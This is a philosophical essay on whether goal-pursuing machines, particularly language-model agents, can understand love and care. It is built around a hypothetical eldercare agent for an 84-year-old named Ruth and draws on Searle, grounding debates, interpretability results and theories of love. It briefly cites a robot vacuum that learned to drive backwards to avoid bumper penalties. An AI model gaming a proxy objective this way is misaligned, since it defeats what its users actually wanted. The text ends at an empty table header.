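# Can Goal-Pursuing Machines Understand Human Values Such as Love and Care?

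## What the question asks

Philosophers and the people who build and study artificial intelligence both ask whether a machine can understand human values. A value here is something people treat as worth having or doing for its own sake, such as friendship or looking after someone who is ill. The machines in question act to reach goals and may feel nothing while doing so. The question became practical when companies began selling software that acts on instructions in ordinary language, because such instructions often involve values. For example, a customer can ask the software to be kind to a grieving client or to keep an eye on a parent.

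Much of the disagreement comes from the word "understand", which has no agreed definition, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out. The paper cites a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues in which the same machine can understand by one account, because it behaves well and passes the tests, and fail to understand by another, because it lacks a suitable internal model of the world. So two people can agree on every fact about a system and still give opposite answers. The word is used even more broadly with love and care, since people also say "you don't understand" to someone who has never experienced something, or who sees it perfectly well and doesn't care.

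### Systems with goals

A goal-directed system selects actions by their expected effect on some outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. The need to adjust rules out objects that produce a useful outcome by luck. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock cuts the flow, but it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would pick a new price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. The paper bases a formal test on this difference, defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

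A thermostat is a borderline case of goal pursuit. It switches the heating on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. But if someone replaced the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room and make the room colder. Its designers would probably have built it differently had they known, so on this account the goal-directedness belongs to the thermostat together with the process that produced it, not to the thermostat alone. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) reaches a similar verdict by comparing descriptions. "If it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting", so mentioning a goal adds little. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett granted the thermostat half a dozen beliefs for the sake of argument, then took most of them back because it has no concept of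 heat and the same mechanism, with different attachments, could control the water level in a tank.

A chess program is a much clearer case. In an earlier paper, *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett observed that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict by following the program. An opponent's best hope was to ask what the most rational move would be, given the aim of checkmate, the rules and the position. Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. If the position changes, the program selects a different move that serves the same end. That end is also simple enough that programmers can define checkmate exactly, and the program can recognise it without help.

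A language model acting as an agent is another kind of goal-pursuing machine. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to act as an assistant or agent. When developers connect it to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, it can work through a long task by planning a step, taking it and using the result to plan the next. Users often specify the goals of such agents in natural language, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Nobody then has to define the goal the way programmers define checkmate, and what the agent does with the user's words depends on how developers trained it.

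### How developers make a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong.

A language model is first trained to predict text. Software splits a huge quantity of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model uses the tokens so far to give a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the one that did. This goes on for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. The text includes a great deal of what people have written about love and care, so the model ends up with a detailed record of how people talk about them. It doesn't yet follow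 instructions reliably. If someone types "How should I look after my mother?", it may return a list of similar questions, because lists like that are common on web pages.

The next stage uses human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this, starting from its GPT-3 model. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained the model to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked competing answers from the model, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever behaviour the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the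 original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues note that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. A model trained this way therefore gives the sort of answer about care that those people liked to read.

More recent systems also learn through reinforcement learning on tasks, mainly mathematics and computer code, where a program can check the answer and reward the model if it is right. No comparable check exists for whether somebody has looked after an old woman well. Developers also train many of these systems to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

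Training gives the model general tendencies (to follow instructions, to give answers that raters would like, to finish tasks), and the particular goal comes from the instruction. Programmers, by contrast, build the goal of checkmate directly into a chess program. There is now some evidence about how a model represents the goal it is given. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model prompts that listed two to four small programming jobs, and located 122 components that carry information about which job comes next. When they took the output of those components a few tokens before the model began a job and injected it into a separate run of the same model, that run correctly described the coming job in words about nine times in ten. When they injected it into a half-written program in another programming language, the model usually did the same job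 in that language, so the signal encodes what to do but not how to do it.

Sen Sharma and colleagues' explanation of how the goal lasts is more surprising. A model of this type can't hold a state in place over a long stretch of text, so they propose that it repeatedly works out the goal from the wording of the task and the progress so far. When they altered what the components picked up from the task description halfway through a job, the model switched to a different job. The experiments used tidy coding exercises, which are very different from tasks in a home kitchen. If the explanation also holds for such tasks, the exact words of an instruction keep steering the system long after the user has typed them.

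Not everyone accepts that such findings reveal real goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and only indicates how well some formal model fits the system. Dennett answered this kind of worry decades ago. He held that people can choose whether to describe a system by its goals, but whether that description predicts its behaviour is a matter of fact. Successful prediction is enough for the question about love and care, which requires only that a machine's behaviour follow a goal, whether or not the machine has goals in some deeper sense. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), thought it sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine "if done conservatively", and the same caution is sensible with language models.

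How hard a system pursues a goal is different from how capable it is. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) scored models from 0 (acting at random) to 1 (doing as well as the model's own skills allow). Most scored below 1. In one test, models had to build the tallest possible two-block tower using noisy measurements of each block's height. Most could estimate a height quite well by measuring repeatedly when that was the whole task, but they stopped measuring too early when it was one step in a larger task. The tests ran in March and April 2025 on models that developers have since replaced, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The distinction is still useful, because a system might have the skill to look after someone and not use it.

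### Ruth

In a hypothetical case, Ruth is 84 and lives alone. She gardens, has fallen once, and wants to stay in her house. Her daughter sets up a language-model agent that can order groceries, book appointments, read a few motion sensors and talk to Ruth through a speaker. She tells the agent, "Take good care of her."

The instruction leaves out nearly everything, including the garden, how much risk of another fall is acceptable, and who decides. A human helper would fill in these gaps without noticing, but machines have a poor record of doing so. *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a 2022 Quanta Magazine column by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into the furniture. He set up a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the robot started driving backwards.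 A system that treats the daughter's instruction this way has failed to understand it in some sense, and "understand" has at least four senses that could apply here.

**Does the system have any thought about care?** The daughter's worry is about her mother. When the system produces the words "Ruth needs care", is anything inside it also about Ruth, or are the words about her only because people read them that way? Philosophers call being about something intentionality. The best-known argument that processing symbols alone cannot produce it is John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man follows rules for arranging characters he cannot read.

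**Can it tell care from neglect in a new situation?** Suppose the motion sensors record no stumbles for a week because Ruth has stopped going outside. A system that only counts stumbles will log a good week, but a good carer would want to know what was wrong. Judging a case like this and explaining the judgement require moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong as well as knowing that it is.

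**Does a machine know what being cared for is like?** Someone who is helped out of the bath after a fall may well feel relief and humiliation together. Experiential knowledge is knowing what such a state is like for the one in it.

**Does the system value Ruth's welfare?** It might classify her welfare as important and still treat it like any other item on a task list. To value her welfare, it would have to be disposed to feel and act for her sake, as well as believing that her welfare is valuable.

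The people around Ruth show how easily someone can have one of these without the others. Her five-year-old great-grandson has thoughts about looking after her, but he couldn't judge whether she should give up the stairs. Her doctor judges very well what Ruth needs, though she is forty and has never had to let a stranger dress her. A swindler who befriends lonely widows may see exactly what would comfort Ruth, and may know from his own life how comfort feels, but he cares about her comfort only as a way to get her savings. Ruth's daughter loves her, but out of fear of another fall she might misjudge what Ruth needs, lock up the gardening tools and make her miserable.

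So, at least among people, a yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the others. That a machine could have one of these capacities without the rest is a further claim. Perhaps nobody can judge care well without having felt anything. If so, a machine without feelings will eventually make mistakes, however good its answers look at first. Theories of love also disagree about how much of love is feeling.

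A fifth matter is whether the system respects what Ruth values. Respect here means giving a person's own values weight in decisions about her life, including values one doesn't share. Suppose Ruth's son is fond of her and knows the garden is her reason for getting up in the morning, but arranges to sell the house because he thinks safety matters more. He understands her in all four earlier senses and still overrides her. Her neighbour, by contrast, thinks kneeling in cold mud at 84 is daft, but carries the compost round for her every spring because it is her garden. The daughter's instruction makes respecting Ruth's values harder, because it doesn't include what Ruth wants.

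People tend to confuse goal pursuit and understanding with consciousness, emotion and intelligence. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is for a person in pain. Emotions are states such as fear or affection, which in people combine a feeling with a judgement about what matters, a shift of attention and a readiness to act. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom Mitchell quotes, defines intelligence roughly as choosing actions that one can expect to achieve one's objectives, given what one has perceived. Feeling is not part of that definition, and a newborn baby presumably feels a good deal although it can achieve very little. Mitchell doubts that intelligence separates so cleanly from goals, values and a social upbringing, and says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports such a separation. Her doubt is about intelligence in general, and a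 system can be goal-directed in the modest sense used here whether or not it has an inner life. Dennett noted that people predict what a chess computer will do from its goals without first settling whether it is conscious. Asking whether Ruth's system understands care therefore doesn't assume that machines are conscious or that they aren't. Of the four senses, only knowing what being cared for is like is directly about consciousness, and whether the others also depend on it is one of the main points in dispute.

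## Can a machine's internal states be about anything?

Suppose Ruth's system writes in its log, "Ruth has not left the bedroom today." Any reader would take this sentence to be about Ruth. A note stuck to her fridge can also be about her, but nobody thinks the note has thoughts about her. The philosopher John Searle argued that the same is true of computers, however well they talk. Many arguments that language models have no thoughts about the world still build on his.

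### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story. Some researchers claimed that the program literally understood the story, a claim Searle called strong AI.

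John Searle tested the idea that running the right program is enough for understanding by imagining himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese characters, and the rules tell him which characters to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the characters coming in are stories and questions, and the ones going out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running the program can't be what produces understanding.

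According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle gave the reasoning its best-known form in 1984, with three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal. They operate on symbols by shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. A belief that it is raining is about the weather.
3. Form doesn't amount to content and isn't enough to produce it.

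It follows that running a program is never enough by itself to have a mind. The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise, since the man has all the formal rules he needs to handle the symbols but doesn't learn what they mean.

Searle denied only that something could think purely because it ran the right program, which is a narrower claim than people often assume. He thought that machines can think, because brains are machines, and that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. In his view, a computer simulation of love is no more love than a simulation of understanding is understanding, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. If he is right, Ruth's system has no thoughts even about her groceries, so its shortcoming isn't specific to love.

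### The systems reply and the robot reply

The most common response to Searle, the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the notes and the stock of characters. People who give this reply deny the third premise, or at least deny that the man's ignorance supports it.

Searle replied that the man could memorise everything, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means hamburger.

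Several philosophers think Searle's Chinese room argument fails. David Cole, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, suggested asking Searle, the man in the room, in Chinese how tall he is or what he had for breakfast. The answers won't describe Searle, because the program supplies a different life story. So if anyone there understands Chinese, it isn't Searle, and his failure to understand doesn't prove that nobody does. Searle replied to an early version of this argument that good answers are the only reason to believe in a second mind, and that the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough. That is a fair objection, but it also applies to him, because his own ignorance of Chinese is his only evidence that there is no second mind.

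Supporters of the robot reply give up on the isolated room and put the computer in a body with a camera and arms. Such a machine could learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them, much as a child does. They accept the third premise but deny that the first describes the whole machine, because a robot has causal connections to things as well as a program.

Searle replied that the camera only delivers more symbols. If he sat inside the robot, some of the characters he received would come from the camera and some of those he sent out would move the arms, but he wouldn't know it. In Ruth's home, for example, the language model receives the motion sensor readings as lines of text giving a room and a time, which are just more tokens to process.

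Jerry Fodor objected that a little man shuffling paper is the wrong kind of connection to the world, and that it doesn't follow that every kind is wrong. David Chalmers made a related point with a parody. In his parody, recipes are purely formal, form isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. The mistake is to treat a running process as though it had only the properties of the written instructions. These objections don't establish which machines have thoughts, but I think the question becomes which causal connections would be enough.

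### Original and derived intentionality

Searle's explanation of the room depends on a distinction between original and derived intentionality. A thought has original (or intrinsic) intentionality, since it is about something without anyone having to interpret it, while a written sentence has derived intentionality, since it is about something only because people read it that way. On Searle's view, whatever aboutness a computer seems to have exists in the minds of its programmers and users. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) illustrates the difference with a thermometer. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, but a thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room has malfunctioned, and it takes a person to see the reading as wrong.

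Dennett rejected the distinction. He had recommended the intentional stance as a strategy for predicting a chess computer's moves, and in *True Believers* he held that to be a believer is simply to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. All intentionality is then derived, including that of people. If we can predict what Ruth's system does across a wide range of situations by treating it as believing that she is in the bedroom, then it does believe that, and the daughter's own belief involves nothing more.

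One objection is that predictive success depends only on behaviour. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each remark in a huge table of prepared replies. We might be able to predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs, though most people would say it has none. Language models work differently. They memorise some passages, but *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) points out that they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Still, Block's example is a good reason to examine what happens inside a system as well as its output.

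Searle's view has a different problem, because he appears to have held that original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. If so, whether a system has thoughts about Ruth depends on whether it could be conscious, and neither its conversation nor its wiring would settle that. Dennett complained that Searle had confused having a meaningful state with being conscious of its meaning. Many philosophers have since tried to explain aboutness without relying on consciousness or on an interpreter.

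### The octopus

Their explanations mostly concern grounding, which is whatever connects a symbol or internal state to the thing in the world it stands for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the problem in 1990 by asking how anyone could learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language, since every word is defined only by more words.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned this into a thought experiment about language models in 2020. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with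 a couple of sticks, it can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone.

Current language models give sensible advice about bears, because people have written a lot of it, so the prediction about behaviour has not held up. The argument still holds, though, because an octopus that had seen more messages could give good advice without ever having connected the word "bear" to bears.

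Some errors look like the octopus's. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test by Tomer Ullman in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The older model GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that the person would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often failed to account for the person being able to see the popcorn. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated that a transparent bag lets people see what is inside. So the model was missing something that any sighted person would know, but a few more words were often enough to supply it.

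Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that a system can be connected to the world without seeing it. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and argue that the important one is referential grounding, which lets an internal state stand for a particular thing. For this, the state must carry information about the thing, and the system's history must have given the state the function of doing so.

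The job matters because without it a state could never be wrong. A common example in philosophy is a frog whose neurons fire when a fly passes, and sometimes when a bee does. If the firing meant whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and the frog would never make a mistake. But if evolution kept that response because it caught flies, then firing at a bee is an error even if nobody interprets the frog, whereas Keshet's thermometer can't be wrong unless someone interprets it.

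Human writing gives language models information about the world, because people's encounters with the world shaped what they wrote. Predicting the next token doesn't obviously give a model's internal states the job of carrying that information, since it rewards the model only for matching text. Mollo and Millière argue that training on human preferences can give them that job, because raters reward factually correct answers, and training then keeps the internal states that help produce them. On this account, having a body and a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Mollo and Millière also allow that some models could achieve grounding in limited domains without training on human preferences. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that they don't claim any of this amounts to understanding language.

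### What would ground "love"

Unlike a bear, love can't be seen. Everyone is a bit like the octopus in having to infer other people's love, sometimes wrongly, from things they can see, such as a neighbour carrying compost or a daughter ringing every evening.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, whose view Millière and Buckner discuss, think that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. They point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear object in the world. On this view, "love" would get its meaning from its links to concepts such as loyalty, jealousy and grief, and text contains plenty of evidence about those links. But it isn't clear that learning which words go together amounts to understanding which claims follow from others. Block's version of the theory also required concepts to connect perception with action,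 which a model that only reads and writes does only in a weak sense, if at all.

The other option is to treat human text as a causal link between the model and love itself. A widower writes that he still lays two places at the table because he loved his wife, and his sentence carries information about love roughly as smoke carries information about fire. A model trained on millions of such sentences is at the end of a causal chain that starts with people loving each other.

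This seems right but incomplete, because love isn't the only thing that produces such sentences. Greeting-card companies and swindlers write them too. A state that responds to all of them might mean "love or a good imitation of it", which is the same problem as the frog's. Prediction could help a little, because stories often reveal the swindler in the end, and a model that told him apart from the widower early on would predict those stories better. Nobody writes about a great deal of love, such as that of a couple who have gardened together for fifty years without talking about their love.

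Preference training helps less with love than with facts. A rater can look up where the Eiffel Tower is, but not whether a piece of advice would help a lonely mother. Training might therefore give a model's states the function of tracking what raters regard as caring, which isn't always what is good for a person.

### Looking inside the models

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) collects the conditions that existing theories place on representation and checks language models against each. Internal states must carry information about the world and affect what the system does. The system must reason with them roughly as people reason with beliefs. Relations among the states must mirror relations among the things they stand for, as when states for similar colours lie close together. Some process of selection must have produced the states.

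Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the rules or the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate small program that reads information from a model's internal activity. It identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. This shows that the activity contains information about the board, but the model might not use it. To test whether it did, the researchers altered the activity to "flip" a square, and the model began choosing moves that were legal on the altered board.

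Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world. They are less sure that the models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. The way models play games suggests that the models have plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive. Millière and Buckner give further reason for caution about beliefs. They report that probes trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had presumably picked up something that only tends to accompany truth.

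The Othello result is hard to extend to love for two reasons. First, the researchers could train their probe because they knew the colour of every square, and no one has a comparable record of who really loves whom. Second, Goldstein and Levinstein concentrate on theories that explain representation through physical processes. They largely set aside theories that base it on conscious experience, because it is hard to say whether AI systems could meet those theories' conditions. Someone who agrees with Searle could therefore accept all their findings without being persuaded that a machine's internal states are about anything.

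Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, prefer to ask how much understanding a model has, and of what sort. They describe three grades:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it, the model brought everything back to the bridge, and even named it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.
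- **Factual understanding**, which they call "state-of-the-world" understanding, connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. Othello-GPT's record of the board is a simple case.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule that explains them. Some small models memorise their training examples for a long time and then abruptly start solving new ones, often while becoming simpler inside. Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart one that had learned to add numbers the way a clock does, where 10 plus 5 makes 3, and found that it had worked out a general method based on rotation around a circle.

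Beckmann and Queloz don't think this makes models like people. A model can run several mechanisms for the same task in parallel, some general and some crude. Later work on Othello-GPT suggests that its board record comes from many local rules that sometimes conflict. A model could also have a good general grasp of neglect alongside a shortcut that treats any quiet week as a good one. The wording of the question might affect which of them determined its answer.

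### Keshet's denial

Keshet accepts none of this as original intentionality. Keshet argues that a language model computes probabilities for the next token and then picks at random from the likely ones, which isn't making a choice, and that its training objective rewards statistical regularities in language without reference to truth. Keshet thinks adding pictures and sound doesn't change much, because models that process them still rely mostly on text and often describe things that aren't there, and that writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't help either, since the model produces it by the same method.

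That last point is correct, but a state could be about Ruth whether or not the system chooses its words. The other points depend heavily on the training objective. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to conclude that models only predict tokens from the fact that they learn by predicting them. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict tokens, and it still developed a usable record of the board. Mollo and Millière would add that preference training introduces a standard of truth that prediction lacks. Keshet also says that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so the disagreement is partly about what these particular machines do.

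Keshet is more persuasive about commitment. When Ruth's daughter says "I'll ring at nine", she takes on an obligation, and she knows that forgetting to call would break her word. Keshet argues that a language model that prints the same sentence has no point of view from which the promise is its own. Even if this is true, the model could still represent Ruth, nine o'clock and the call.

### What this settles about "care"

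A language model's states could be about care, according to several of the main theories that explain aboutness through physical processes, even though the model has no body and learned to predict text. It also doesn't matter much that care is invisible, since people too learn the word largely from what others say and do. But fluent talk about care doesn't show that a model has thoughts about it, because Block's lookup table could produce the same talk.

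It is still an open question whether a system must be conscious for its states to be about anything, and whether anything can mean something to a system with nothing at stake. Even without those requirements, it is hard to say what a given state is about. Suppose a state in Ruth's system changes when she stops going into the garden, and this change leads the system to ask her what is wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions would give good grounds for saying that the state represents something about Ruth. It might represent that she is unhappy, or only that the sensor by the back door is no longer being triggered. To find out, someone would have to see what the system does when she is unhappy but still goes into the garden every day.

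## What love and care are, and which parts require feeling

Ruth's daughter told the system to "take good care of her", and "care" can mean either the work of looking after someone or an attitude toward them. A bored night nurse may do the work very well, and a son on another continent may have the attitude but do none of the work. Philosophers who write about love mostly mean the attitude, and they disagree about how much of it is feeling. Some of their accounts rule out love in a machine without feelings, and others leave it possible.

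### A matter of the will

Harry Frankfurt, in *Some Mysteries of Love* (2000), defines love roughly as a disinterested concern for the flourishing of the beloved, meaning that the lover wants the beloved's good for its own sake. A nephew who looks after Ruth's health because he hopes for an inheritance doesn't love her in this sense. Frankfurt accepts that love often comes with strong feelings and a flattering opinion of the beloved, but he thinks neither is essential. He thinks love depends on the lover's will, which includes what the lover treats as a reason, how they order their priorities and what they can't bring themselves to do.

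Frankfurt adds that nobody can simply choose whom to love, and that love doesn't depend on the beloved's merits. He loved his own children before he knew much about them, and they became precious to him because he loved them. He thinks parents' love for small children is about the purest kind, because romance involves too many distractions.

Frankfurt borrows a case from Bernard Williams to show how love gives people reasons to act. A man can save only one of two drowning people, and one is his wife. Williams says that if the man stops to reflect that saving one's wife is permissible in such situations, he has had one thought too many. Frankfurt replies that the right number is zero, because if the man loves her, her distress is already his reason to jump in.

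Ruth's system seems to do poorly by this standard. If Sen Sharma and colleagues are right that a language model repeatedly infers its goal from the wording of its instructions, the system's help for Ruth depends on a sentence her daughter typed. But a human brain must also maintain its goals somehow, and Frankfurt's account is about what an agent treats as a reason, whatever the mechanism.

A machine without feelings could meet one requirement of love in this sense, which is to pursue something for its own sake. A chess program already pursues checkmate that way. In his later book *The Reasons of Love* (2004), Frankfurt says that a lover also identifies with the beloved's interests and so benefits or suffers along with her. This requirement is harder for a machine to meet. A chess program, for example, isn't worse off for losing. So even an account that places love in the will may need a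 lover for whom things can go well or badly. Whether that is possible without needs of one's own is also disputed.

### Awareness of a person, and a shared history

David Velleman thinks that philosophers who define love by an aim, Frankfurt among them, have made a mistake. People dearly love cranky grandfathers and meddlesome aunts whose company they can't stand. Velleman says that when he thinks of a close friend, he doesn't feel an urge to do something for him. Someone whose love consisted of constant urges to help, share and please would be a nightmare to live with. (Anyone who has used an over-eager software assistant will recognise the type.)

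Velleman instead describes love as an awareness of a person's value that disarms our emotional defences against them. That value is their capacity to care about things and act for reasons. He takes the idea from Immanuel Kant's account of respect, in which awareness of the same value checks our tendency to use people for our own ends. When love lowers our defences, we easily feel sympathy, but also hurt and anger. That would explain why people who love someone are quick to help without always wanting to.

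Velleman distinguishes satisfying someone's wish from acting for her sake, and this distinction is awkward for any goal-directed system. Suppose a stranger on the bus gives Ruth his seat because he sees that an old lady wants to sit down. He would do the same for any old lady. If her grandson gives up his seat for her sake, his motive includes Ruth herself as well as the result. A goal-directed system works towards outcomes, and Velleman denies that love is an attitude to outcomes at all. He also thinks love lowers our emotional defences, and the system has none to lower. An engineer might count that as an advantage, because nothing stops the system from paying attention to Ruth, but paying attention to her isn't the same as being open to hurt from her.

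Velleman's point is more convincing about love than about care. Ruth might be happy with a friend who loves her but rarely thinks of doing anything for her, whereas she couldn't rely on a carer like that.

In "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003), Niko Kolodny argues that our reasons for loving someone lie in our relationship with them. On his view, a mother has reason to love her son, and not some other boy with the same charms, because he is her son. She values the relationship as an end, and she values him for his own sake because of it. *On "Love as Valuing a Relationship"* (2007), a blog essay, accepts this as an account of our reasons for loving but argues that it runs into "bootstrapping" problems as an account of what love is. For example, a friendship consists largely of two people's concern for each other, so their concern can't just be a response to a friendship that already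 exists.

A system that has kept Ruth's diary for two years has a history with her. But for Kolodny, valuing someone also includes emotional vulnerability, a disposition to feel glad when that person does well and distressed when they do badly. His definition therefore includes feeling, unlike the one in Frankfurt's lecture.

### Caring as a pattern of emotions

The philosopher Bennett Helm makes emotion still more central in Big Questions Online's *What Is the Role of Love in Human Freedom?* He grants that heat-seeking missiles and chess computers have goals and in some sense "perceive" which action will serve them. But he says they don't care about anything, because caring about something means being emotionally affected by what happens to it. Someone who cares about a thing is afraid when it is in danger, relieved when the danger passes, angry or disappointed when it is harmed, and joyful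 when it does well. Helm thinks dogs and cats can care in this way.

The emotions involved in caring have to be consistent with one another. If Ruth is afraid for her roses on a frosty night, she ought to be relieved in the morning to find them alive. If she were afraid every time but then felt nothing, whether the roses had lived or died, we would doubt that they mattered to her. Helm calls this consistency a "rationality of import" and describes it as essentially emotional.

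Love is deeper than this kind of caring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on love points out that I can care about a person for her own sake just as I care about my dog, which is too impersonal for love. Helm suggests that a lover also values what the beloved values, for the beloved's sake, and feels pride and shame on her behalf. Ruth's neighbour, who thinks kneeling in cold mud is daft, might love her in Helm's sense if he came to be proud of her sweet peas.

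Agnieszka Jaworska also treats caring as a structured set of emotions and desires that unfolds as the other person's fortunes change. In "Caring and Internality" (2007), she argues that caring doesn't require being able to reflect on one's own motives, so young children can care. Ruth's five-year-old great-grandson can't judge whether she should stop using the stairs, but he may care about her as much as anyone does.

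Samuel Scheffler asks the more general question of what it takes to value something. In his essay "Valuing", he gives at least four conditions, which apply to people and projects alike:

1. One believes that the thing is good or worthy.
2. One is susceptible to a range of emotions about it, depending on what happens.
3. One tends to experience those emotions as appropriate.
4. One is disposed to treat facts about it as reasons for acting.

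The second condition is the emotional vulnerability that Kolodny also requires. It separates valuing a thing from merely believing it to be valuable. Most people, for example, believe astronomy is valuable but don't mind when clouds hide the stars. A machine might meet the first and fourth conditions by representing Ruth's welfare as important and planning around it. But a machine with no feelings would fail the second condition, and so also the third, which depends on it.

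Is that a good reason to deny that it cares? A mother with severe depression might feel nothing for months but still get up every night to feed her baby. It would be cruel, and probably false, to say she doesn't love him. Frankfurt can easily explain her love, because her will is intact. Defenders of the emotional accounts can answer that love requires only a disposition to feel, which illness can block without destroying, and that her distress at feeling so little shows she still has it. I think that answer works for her, but it doesn't help the machine, which has no such disposition.

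A machine might still have the pattern without the feeling. Feeling is only one part of an emotion, and some language models contain representations of emotions that influence their behaviour. Ruth's system could check on her more often when the path ices over and less often when the ice melts. Helm wouldn't accept this as caring, since in *Emotional Reason* (2001) he calls emotions "felt evaluations". Someone who thinks the pattern is enough for caring could accept it, but would need to explain why a thermostat with a very complicated schedule doesn't care about the temperature.

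### Care as work

Care ethics, a mostly feminist tradition, starts from the fact that people depend on one another. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik explains that older theories describe such relationships badly because they tend to treat morality as a bargain in which independent adults trade off their interests. A father's interests expand to include those of his helpless infant, so he isn't bargaining with the child.

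In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings writes that the carer first gives receptive attention to what the other person is going through and needs, which she calls "engrossment". The carer's energy then shifts from her own projects to the other person's, which Noddings calls "motivational displacement". The other person must also recognise the care and respond to it, if only with a smile. If Ruth's daughter tries hard for a year to look after her but Ruth never feels looked after, the caring is incomplete on Noddings's account.

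A machine can apparently do well on this last point. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching* describes a review of 23 studies by Ong and colleagues (2026), in which people rated text written by AI as more empathic than text written by humans, even when the humans were trained supporters, such as crisis-line responders. In the most common design, though, outsiders rated replies to written descriptions of people in need. A reply can impress an outsider without helping the person in need. And for Noddings, the recipient's response completes an act of caring that someone has already begun, so a warm response from the recipient doesn't by itself establish that any caring took place.

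Joan Tronto, in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), moves furthest from the carer's state of mind. She divides care into four phases, each with its own virtue:

- **Caring about** means noticing that there is a need, which takes attentiveness.
- **Taking care of** means accepting responsibility for doing something about it.
- **Care-giving** is the hands-on work, which takes competence.
- **Care-receiving** is the response of the person cared for, which shows whether the care met the need. It calls for responsiveness to her point of view.

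One week, the sensors recorded no stumbles because Ruth had stopped going outside. The system had detected the risk of a fall and monitored it competently, but it never found out how the week had been for her. A better system could ask her, and it wouldn't need to feel anything to do so. Responsibility is a harder problem, because Keshet's doubt about whether a language model can make a promise its own also applies here. If the system can't be answerable for Ruth, some person or company has to be.

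| Account | What it demands | Could a system without feelings meet it? |
|---|---|---|
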